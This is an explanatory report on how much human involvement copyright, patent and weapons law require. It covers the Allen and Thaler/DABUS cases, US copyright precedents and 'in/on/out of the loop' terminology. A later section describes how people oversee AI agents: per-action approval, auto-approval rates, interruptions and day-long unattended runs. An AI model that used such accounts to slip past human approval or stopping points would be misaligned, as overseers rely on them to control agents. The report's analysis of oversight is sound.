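# How much human involvement counts in copyright, patent and weapons law, and what that means for overseeing AI agents

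## What the three areas of law ask about human involvement

Copyright law, patent law and the law of armed conflict developed separately and serve different purposes, but all three now apply to machines that do work people used to do. In each, a legal result can depend on how much of the work a person still did. In the United States, a copyright requires a human author and a patent requires a human inventor. In weapons law and the diplomacy around it, governments argue over how much control people must keep over an attack. *Human involvement* here means anything a person does in a process that a machine also carries out, from typing an instruction to sitting beside an off switch. Cases are the easiest way to see how much involvement is enough, and for what purpose.

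In 2022 Jason Allen typed prompts into Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from text, and chose the result he liked best. He altered it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and applied to register a copyright in the whole image. According to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), he had gone through at least 624 prompts and revisions. The US Copyright Office offered to register only what Allen had added himself, and refused the application when he declined. In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office argues that Allen supplied ideas and the software produced the picture, however hard he worked on the prompts. Allen sued, and the dispute is over whether his prompting and choosing amounted to making the picture. The case was still pending in a Colorado federal court in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's post *Can AI Prompting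 Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

The second case is a protein design campaign described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). The company's staff chose a set of target proteins and asked its AI model, Claude, to design small proteins that would bind to them, an early step towards some kinds of drug. They wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then left Claude to work in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, generated candidates, put them through rounds of optimisation and picked the ones to test. The staff approved requests for things like network access, kept the computers running and ordered the designs from outside laboratories. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets. If one of those became a medicine and the company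 wanted to patent it, it would have to name a person as inventor, and it isn't obvious whom.

The third is a much older technology, the naval mine, which can detect a ship by its sound. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* points out that human programmers define the acoustic signatures that set off such a mine, but that once somebody has laid it, the mine selects and engages its target with no operator. People have therefore decided what sort of vessel it will sink, and where, but whether that is enough human involvement depends a good deal on which ships pass afterwards.

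### What each body of law protects

A copyright gives its owner exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy and distribute it. It covers *expression*, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds, but anyone may use the idea behind them. For a limited time, a patent bars others from making, using or selling an invention without the owner's permission. In the United States, both are based on one clause of the Constitution, which lets Congress secure exclusive rights "for limited Times to Authors and Inventors".

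Copyright and patents benefit authors and inventors, along with whoever employs them or has bought their rights. If the human contribution is too small, they lose their exclusive rights. Anyone may then reproduce the picture that Midjourney made for Allen, and a rival firm may manufacture the drug. A drug company could lose its main reason to pay for clinical trials, but the shortfall doesn't directly hurt anyone, and people who can copy for free are better off.

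International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, is a set of rules that seek to limit the effects of armed conflict, partly by restricting the means and methods of warfare, according to *What is IHL?*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). ICRC's *Whom does IHL protect?* (2017) describes those it protects as the victims of war, including civilians and combatants who have laid down their arms. So, unlike in copyright and patent law, the person whose involvement is in question, the operator or the commander, is not the person who gains or loses by it. Allen is the one who loses out if Allen did too little, but the crew of a fishing boat may be harmed if the people who laid the mine did too little.

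Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* argued that weapons that choose targets without a human decision could not comply with IHL and would also remove the non-legal checks on killing civilians. Stop Killer Robots' summary, *Losing Humanity report*, adds that the obstacles to holding anyone accountable would make the law a weaker deterrent. The claim about compliance is partly a forecast of what machines would be able to perceive and judge, so it needs checking against machines built since 2012. The concern about accountability holds up better because it would remain even if the weapons were very accurate.

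### Contribution and control

The question "how much did the person do?" can be about contribution or control. *Contribution* is what a person put into a result, judged afterwards by tracing where each part of the result came from. *Control* is a person's ability to determine, limit or stop what a system does and what follows from it, whether or not they use that ability.

Control and contribution often go together, and a painter with a brush has plenty of both, but with machines a person can have one without the other. Anthropic's staff could have stopped the protein work by refusing Claude's requests for network access. That is a real form of control, but refusing or granting access contributes nothing to the sequence of a protein. The mine's designers, by contrast, contributed the signature that sets it off, but they have no control by the time a ship comes near unless they built in a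 way to recall or disarm it.

The sources use these terms less consistently. In its 2025 report on AI, the Copyright Office wrote that prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" for a user to count as the author of the output. The Office treats control over the picture as evidence of contribution to it, in the sense used above. In Allen's case, it was concerned with whether he had determined the shapes and colours in the finished image, not whether he could have switched Midjourney off. "Control" in a copyright ruling is therefore a different standard from "control" in a paper on weapons.

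### A right, a permission, a responsibility

The legal consequence of human involvement also matters. Lawmakers can grant a right because a person was involved, permit an act only if a person is involved, or hold a person responsible for what happened.

Copyright and patents belong to the first kind. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), from the US patent office, restates that only natural persons can be inventors and applies one standard whether or not AI helped. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) reports that the office regards AI systems as "analogous to laboratory equipment". A microscope gets no patent, so on that view everything turns on what the people in the laboratory contributed. (Stephen Thaler, who tried to have machines recognised as author and inventor, tested the outer limit of this in court.)

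Where the issue is permission, human involvement looks more like a licence condition. A 2024 White House framework forbids federal agencies to use AI intended to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The rule makes a person's presence a condition of going ahead, but the person earns nothing by being there. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, set a similar condition. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains that a weapon outside the default limits needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding.

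Responsibility usually comes up after something has gone wrong. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who had developed or deployed that system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine takes the blame, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

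A person can do enough for one of these purposes and too little for another. Someone who publishes a defamatory picture made with Midjourney may well be held legally responsible for it without being its author. Roughly, rights depend on what the person contributed, permission depends on how much control they had, and responsibility depends on both, because it matters what they did and what they could have prevented.

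### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials have a shorthand for all this. "The loop" is a decision-making process, and the idea of a human inside it goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a review for NASA, sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. For weapons, Human Rights Watch gave the terms their usual definitions:

- *In the loop*: the weapon needs a human command before it selects a target and delivers force.
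- *On the loop*: the weapon can do both by itself, while an operator supervises and can override it.
- *Out of the loop*: the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" are hard to apply because they depend on which process counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a paper on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the guidance to the target. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is "in" or "on" the loop depending on whether the process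 is driving the car or keeping a distance from the one ahead. The jurist James Baker goes further, arguing that with AI a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. By that reasoning, even a naval mine has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer excludes anything.

Even when the loop is clearly defined, the labels show a person's position but not what the person does there. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but in so short a window that one former operator said the job "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". That operator is formally in the loop, just as a person who deliberated over every shot would be. Human Rights Watch's earlier definition of "fully autonomous weapons" includes systems with someone technically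 on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have counted nine roles that humans in the loop play, from correcting the system's errors to acting as a "warm body" whose purpose is to preserve a job.

DiNapoli would replace the labels for targeting with "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which people must keep real and not just formal control over the use of force. Dropping the labels may go too far, because they can still be useful descriptions even though they can't serve as a threshold. For example, "out of the loop" quickly conveys that nobody can intervene once a mine is in the water.

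*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to describing what people do. It sorts AI systems by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles name activities but not how carefully the user performs them, so an approver may read every request or just click "yes" to all of them.

### AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on the world, with little direction between steps. Under some definitions, a system only needs tools for taking actions. An agent's work can still involve people, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

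Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a present-day example. A user describes what they want, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made around 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are best treated as approximate, because Anthropic was studying its own product and used an AI model to classify the decisions. The division of labour is close to Allen's, with the person describing the result and the machine making most of the decisions about how to produce it.

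By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which becomes tedious when there are many. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't measure how often they should have stepped in. Across Anthropic's wider business, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The median unattended stretch in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest were growing, and the protein sessions later that year ran for a day or two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI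 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of action lengthen. It recommends human decisions at chosen points instead, with more of them where an action is risky or hard to undo.

When an AI agent takes many steps unsupervised, it therefore raises both forms of the question about human involvement that came up with the picture, the protein and the mine. Afterwards, someone may want to know how much of the result a person contributed. While the agent is running, somebody has to be able to stop it and to notice when they should.

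People are already disputing the first of these outside court. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested. Mestre also said that the finding matched unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

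## Whether a human is required at all: the DABUS and Creativity Machine cases

In the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes, both sides accept that people took part but disagree about how much. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler, by contrast, told copyright and patent offices that his machines had produced a picture and two inventions on their own, and he still applied for the rights.

Thaler's applications raised the question of whether there must be a human author or inventor at all. Nearly every court that heard Thaler said yes. The courts seldom had to decide how much a person must do to count as an author or inventor, which is a question of degree, because Thaler had disclaimed any contribution of his own. His defeats therefore don't settle the case of Jason Allen, who does claim to be an author.

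When Thaler applied to register the picture in May 2019, he named the "Creativity Machine" as author and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine", according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. For his American patents, he maintained that he had not contributed to the conception (the mental part of inventing) of either invention, as the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) records. In Britain, his patent attorney wrote that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS", the system Thaler named as inventor. Thaler described DABUS as one type of Creativity Machine, which is why some accounts credit it with the picture too.

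No court checked whether DABUS created the inventions. Lord Kitchin noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that nobody had ever investigated this. The American patent office didn't challenge Thaler's account, and in Australia both sides agreed to it. The judgments therefore explain how the law treats a machine that invents alone, if one exists, but they are not evidence that DABUS is one. Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

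### The picture

The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, because a human being had not created it. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he confirmed that the work lacked "traditional human authorship" and challenged the requirement of human authorship itself. In the district court he argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", but the judge held that he had waived this argument by not raising it with the Office. He contested that holding in a single sentence on appeal.

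The D.C. Circuit did not consider whether making and using the machine made Thaler the author, which may have been his stronger argument. The court said the rule requires only that the author be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". But it said this only in passing, and the Copyright Office has been stricter with people who do claim authorship.

The court relied on the text of the Copyright Act of 1976 to conclude that an author must be human. The Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. A copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, a transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.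 Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that an owner maintains and repairs.

The judges accepted that no single one of these provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship, and relied on all of them together. Many authors have no children, for example, and the court itself pointed to married women in the nineteenth century, who wrote copyrighted works while the law barred them from owning the copyrights. Companies are a harder counterexample because the Act lets an employer count as the author of a "work made for hire". The court answered that the employer is only "considered" the author, meaning that the law transfers to the employer the rights in something a human made.

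The history supported the same conclusion. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and in 1978 a commission set up by Congress described the computer as an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. The court used this description as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, so its poor fit with software that produces pictures nobody specified didn't matter. Because the ruling interprets the statute, Congress could change the rule by amending it. The judges acknowledged this with a reference to Data, the android in *Star Trek*, saying that Congress and the Copyright Office can deal with machines that respond to economic incentives if they ever arrive.

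Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomed the ruling but expected its practical effect to be "thin", because people can still protect work they make with the help of AI.

In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case with all its judges, according to Schwabe's *Court Rules AI Can't Author a Copyrighted Work* (2025). Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court that October, and the Solicitor General, who represents the government there, urged the justices to reject the petition. They rejected it without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

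A refusal like this sets no precedent and doesn't mean that the justices agree with the court below. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) describes the D.C. Circuit's opinion as left standing but "unaddressed". Other federal appeals courts can still disagree with it, although the Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that authors must be human. Whether the Constitution itself requires a human author is also unsettled, because the D.C. Circuit found no need to decide that. The refusal also leaves open whether a person who builds and runs a machine can be the author of its pictures. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides had asked the justices to clarify the position of substantially AI-generated works, but the justices did not do so. Schneider (2026), in *The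 Final Word?*, calls the refusal the end of the road for Thaler "at least for now".

Thaler had also changed his position slightly in his petition. He asked the justices about works made without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to *Thaler v Perlmutter*, a page from the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the test cases. That wording covers more than pictures made "autonomously by machine", because it leaves room for a less direct human contribution. The justices may have thought that the question no longer fitted the record, but they gave no reasons.

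### The food container and the light beacon

One of the two inventions was a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with matching bumps and hollows inside and out. The other was a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. Thaler and his collaborators filed applications for both around the world as test cases, and the outcomes depended on the wording of each patent law.

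The US Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and found no such indication in the Act. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Because the judges found the text unambiguous, they saw no need to consider the nature of invention. They did not rule on inventions people make with AI assistance.

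The British statute, the Patents Act 1977, defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Everyone it lists as eligible for a patent must either be the inventor or claim through the inventor. All five Supreme Court justices held that the inventor must be a natural person and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no claim. Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the court below, had accepted that DABUS was not an inventor. He would still have let the applications proceed, because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was and it was not the patent office's role to judge whether he was right. The Supreme Court replied that the office needn't investigate plausible statements but can act when a statement is legally impossible on its face.

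In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the European Patent Office's appeal board held that an inventor, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is a person with legal capacity. Thaler's fallback was to name no inventor and claim the patent as DABUS's owner and creator. The board agreed that the duty to name an inventor arguably falls away when no human inventor exists. But applicants who aren't the inventor must still show how the right to the patent passed to them from an inventor, and Thaler couldn't. The board acknowledged that an AI-generated invention might therefore be patentable while nobody had a right to the patent, and it left the problem to legislators.

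Thaler came closest to winning in court in Australia, where a single judge accepted in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed that decision in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), holding that every right to a patent under the Australian Act derives from an inventor and that the law rests on the assumption that inventions come from a human mind. The High Court, Australia's highest, refused leave to appeal that November. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also ruled against Thaler in January 2025, holding that the Japanese Patent Act provides for patents only on inventions by natural persons.

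South Africa is the exception, since its patent office issued the first patent naming an AI inventor in 2021, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human Not AI* (2022). The office checks an application's formalities but doesn't examine its substance before granting a patent, so the grant is little evidence that South African law allows a machine to be an inventor. When Thaler cited the patent, the Federal Circuit replied only that the South African office had not been interpreting the US Patent Act.

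The courts' agreement is good evidence of what the statutes mean, but much weaker evidence about whether the statutes are right, because many judges declined to consider that question. The Australian court thought the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency", but left them to others.

### The German ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice got further into the matter than the other courts, partly because Thaler gave it more to choose from. According to the English translation of the German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), he put forward four versions of his application for the food container:

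- DABUS is the inventor, care of Stephen Thaler.
- The application needs no inventor.
- Thaler is the inventor, but the description of the invention states that an AI called DABUS created it.
- Thaler is the inventor, "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention".

The court allowed only the last. Like the other courts, it held that an inventor must be a natural person. German law gives an inventor a right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, and a machine can hold neither.

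The two versions that name Thaler are very similar, but the court distinguished them by their clarity. If the form names Thaler and the description states that DABUS created the invention, a reader can't tell whether DABUS was a tool or whether Thaler is contradicting his own form. The court also objected on procedural grounds to changing the description at that stage. The wording about prompting avoids that ambiguity because it presents DABUS as a tool that Thaler used. The court called the extra words "legally irrelevant", so the patent office can disregard them.

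To explain how Thaler could be the inventor when, in his view, DABUS had done the inventing, the court borrowed from its case law on joint inventors. A person's contribution doesn't have to be inventive by itself, as long as it "significantly influenced the overall success". Contributions don't count if they made no real difference to the solution or were made on another person's instructions. Germany's own summary for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, in *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, uses "substantially influenced", so it would be unwise to read much into the English adverb.

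The court did not explain which activities meet this standard. It mentioned making, owning or possessing the AI system, special programming or training, starting the search that led to the invention, and checking and choosing among the results. Legal scholars disagree about all of these. The court thought it did not have to settle the disagreement because, on current scientific knowledge, no system looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence", so there would always be a person to name as the inventor.

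Even if people influence every AI system, it doesn't follow that someone significantly influenced each invention the system produces. The developers of a general-purpose model have a slight influence on everything it produces. A user who types a one-line request starts the search and may do nothing else. One of them may always pass the test, but the court assumed this without showing it. The court's narrower claim, that some human preparation is always present, still holds for Anthropic's protein campaign, where people picked the targets and wrote the prompt.

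The lower court had excluded machines because German law honours the inventor as a person, and the Federal Court of Justice agreed that an inventor is someone whose creative activity produced the invention. Yet it allowed Thaler to be named as the inventor, though by his own account he had done little more than set the machine going. The best defence of this result is that whether a person counts as an inventor is a legal judgement, so Thaler's view of his own role isn't binding. An applicant may credit a machine with the main contribution and still be wrong to think that no human qualifies.

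The ruling was also narrow. The court held that Thaler had clearly named an inventor and that the patent office doesn't check whether such a statement is correct. It did not find that Thaler was the inventor. Someone who believes they are the real inventor can sue to take over the application, but with a machine like DABUS there may be no such person, in which case nobody has much reason to object. In practice, naming a person on the form could be enough to satisfy the human requirement.

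The title of *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*, from the American law firm Foley & Lardner, goes a bit far. The decision was about naming an inventor, Thaler had not yet requested examination of the application, and the court left open whether the use of AI might count against an invention when an examiner asks if it was obvious. Another firm, Finnegan, thinks the ruling is consistent because a human still controlled what caused the invention, but wonders whether it would survive systems that need no human preparation. It might not, because the court rejected the version with no inventor on the grounds that a human could always be found. The European board had taken Thaler's word that there was no human inventor, and so found a gap in the law that the German judges did not think existed.

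Switzerland has since reached much the same result as Germany. In June 2025 its Federal Administrative Court refused to have DABUS entered as inventor but accepted Thaler's alternative request to be entered himself.

### The argument for machine authors and inventors

Most of these judgments are about the wording of statutes, but Thaler also had an argument about what the law should be trying to do. Put together from his various filings, it runs roughly like this:

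1. Machines now produce inventions and pictures that would earn protection if a person had made them.
2. Patents and copyrights exist to encourage new work, so withholding them here discourages people from building and running such machines.
3. An application should identify the true source of the work, and a human-only rule pushes applicants to name somebody else.
4. A machine can't own anything, so the rights should go to its owner.

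Thaler argued that offices should name the machine as author or inventor and give the right to the machine's owner. In the DABUS case, he told the European Patent Office that "machines should not own patents".

The European board largely accepted the first premise, agreeing that how somebody arrives at an invention plays no apparent role in whether it is patentable. Thaler made a related argument in the United States, citing a Patent Act provision that the way an invention is made doesn't count against its patentability. The Federal Circuit answered that this provision concerns obviousness, not who may be an inventor. The premise can therefore be true without entitling Thaler to a patent.

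On incentives, the *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* (2024) argued that the purpose of the Copyright Act requires protection for AI-generated works. The D.C. Circuit first replied that machines don't respond to economic incentives. That is true, but Thaler was concerned about the people who build and operate them. The court's second and better reply was that those people can still claim rights in what they make with AI's assistance. This meets the concern only if they do enough to count as authors. Someone who leaves the machine to work alone gets no rights, so the strength of the court's answer depends on how much human involvement authorship requires, a question the court had set aside.

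The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments "speculative", and neither American judgment cites evidence on whether the human requirement slows innovation. Companies have kept building more capable systems since Thaler lost, which suggests that rights in autonomous output aren't essential to AI development. Drug companies might disagree, because they have to pay for clinical trials.

The honesty premise is stronger than the courts allowed. The European board answered that the public has no right to know who invented something, since inventors can ask the office to leave their names out. It added that an applicant who wants to credit the machine can do so in the description. The Artificial Inventor Project's *European Patent Office Legal Board of Appeal Issues Decision in J08/20 DABUS* described the decision as offering a "path forward". But when Thaler asked to put such a sentence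 in his German description, the court there refused because it cast doubt on his claim to be the inventor. Applicants can therefore disclose the machine's part as long as they don't deny their own. The German judges didn't think this required anyone to lie, since in their view some person always contributes enough to count as the inventor. That is little help to an applicant who sincerely disagrees. Applicants who would rather avoid the subject can leave the machine out, since the office doesn't check.

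Still, applicants could honestly disclose an AI's role without naming it as the inventor. A separate line on the application form would inform the public just as well without giving DABUS a legal status.

Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS fared worst. He compared himself to the owner of a fruit tree, who owns the fruit, and in the UK case to a farmer who owns a cow and therefore its calf. The UK Supreme Court replied that this doctrine, called accession, covers tangible things that come from other tangible things, and an idea for a container isn't tangible. An Australian official had already pointed out that the tree never owns the fruit, so the tree's owner doesn't acquire the fruit from the tree, whereas the patent statute requires an applicant to derive title from the inventor. Thaler had also filed a document in the United States assigning DABUS's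 rights to himself, but DABUS had no rights to assign. His copyright argument, that the machine was an employee producing work for hire, likewise failed because without a human author there was no copyright to pass to an employer.

The Australian judges also rejected the choice Thaler offered them between recognising DABUS and leaving its inventions without patents. Whether a human inventor existed was a question of law, so the parties couldn't settle it by agreement, and it "remains undecided". The judges thought it might have mattered that Thaler owned the source code and the computer and paid the running costs. They said that if Parliament recognised AI inventors, it would have to decide whether the patent should go to, for example, the machine's owner, the software's developer, the owner of the copyright in the code or the person who supplied the data.

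For DABUS the choice would hardly matter, because Thaler filled most of those roles himself. But most people who use AI today rent it from the company that built and owns it. If the machine's owner automatically got the rights, the copyright in Allen's picture would go to the company behind Midjourney, unless the company had agreed to give it up.

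## Copyright in the United States: control over expression

In American copyright law, a person must have determined a work's expression to be its author. In a picture, expression includes things like the pose of a figure or the fall of the light. Owning the machine that produced the work isn't enough. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that the outputs of generative AI can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". What counts as sufficient depends on the individual case.

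*Thaler v. Perlmutter* established only that copyright requires a human author. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) predicts that the ruling in Jason Allen's case will be the first from a court on how much a person must do when working with AI. Until then, both sides have to argue from older cases about cameras, telephone directories and hired programmers.

### Cameras, directories and hired programmers

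In the 1880s Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company copied the portrait. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and considered whether the portrait was a mere mechanical reproduction or came from an idea in the photographer's mind. Although a camera had formed the image, the Court held that Sarony was its author because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face.

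Copyright protects a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, explained this reading of *Sarony* in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008). Courts therefore have to look at authorship feature by feature. *Meshwerks* binds the judge in Allen's case because it comes from the appeals court for the region that includes Colorado.

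In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory's alphabetical list of names and numbers wasn't creative enough to protect. An author's contribution needs only minimal creativity, and a slightly creative choice or arrangement of facts is enough. But the Court also held that hard work alone doesn't justify copyright, and that protection covers only the parts of a work that are original to the author. Allen relies on the low threshold for creativity, and the Copyright Office relies on the limits on protection.

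Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so someone who only supplies them isn't an author. The US Copyright Office cites a 1989 case, *S.O.S. v. Payday*, in which a woman had told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code, and the court held that she wasn't an author of the program. A year later another court reached the same conclusion about a builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

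An author can still leave the physical work to others. In 1991 an appeals court held that a man who had assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm "in specific detail" could be the author of the combined map, because the printers only had to transcribe it. The map differs from the floor plan in how many expressive decisions were left to the person carrying out the work. The head of the Copyright Office raised the same issue in 1965, asking whether a computer was merely an "assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the expression.

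### Three ways to get protection

The U.S. Copyright Office collected more than 10,000 public comments for *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), about half of them on this subject. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that using AI as an aid doesn't affect copyright. A novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book is still its author.

A person can have rights in three things when a finished work contains AI-generated material. One is human expression that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with rosebuds by hand, then put the drawing into an image generator with text prompts. The resulting image, *Rose Enigma*, looks three-dimensional but keeps the mask's outline, the placement of the features and the arrangement of the stems. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and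 AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office registered those elements after Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic modelling and the lighting.

A person can also have copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated pieces, as an anthologist can in a collection of other people's poems. Finally, someone may creatively alter AI-generated material enough for the alterations themselves to qualify for copyright, according to Office guidance quoted in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025). In both cases the underlying AI-generated material stays unprotected.

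A lawsuit filed in May 2026 concerns human expression that is still visible in an AI program's output. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had the program redo the photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused several times to register the result because the program had generated the expressive elements. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen because Sahni's original photograph is still perceptible in the picture. That seems right for the composition, but the argument seems weaker for the brushwork, because choosing a style is closer to having an idea than to painting in that style. The *Rose Enigma* solution would be to register what survives from the photograph and disclaim the rest, though a photograph is harder to separate from brushstrokes than a line drawing is from its shading.

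### Why prompts alone aren't enough

The Office treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea. To illustrate this in its report, the Office asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with directions about lighting and style. According to the Copyright Alliance, the picture included things the prompt had specified, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the human hand that also appeared.

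In its brief against Allen, the Office adds examples from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney warned in its documentation that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image that included a cake.

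The reasoning from these examples goes roughly like this:

1. A prompt leaves most of the visible features of a picture open.
2. The same prompt can produce pictures in which those features differ widely.
3. So something other than the prompt determined them, namely the model and the random noise from which it starts.
4. An author is the person who determines such features, so the person who wrote the prompt isn't the author of the picture.

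Unpredictable output is only evidence that the user lacked control. The Office wrote that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". This distinction is sensible because an outcome can become predictable without the user determining any more of it. Many image generators let users fix the starting noise, so that the same prompt gives the same cat every time, but a user who does this still hasn't chosen the breed.

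Entering more prompts doesn't help either, in the Office's view. The Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Granting copyright for hours spent would also bring back the reward for hard work that *Feist* rejected. By this reasoning, Allen's 624 prompts count for no more than the seven used to make Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that became an internet craze. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the current legal battle over who owns that character, if anyone does.

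### The comic, the cheese and the opera

Kashtanova had an earlier dispute with the Office over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney. The Office registered the book but began proceedings to cancel the registration in October 2022, after learning how Kashtanova had made it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, Kashtanova argued that the images contained the "modicum of creativity" that *Feist* requires.

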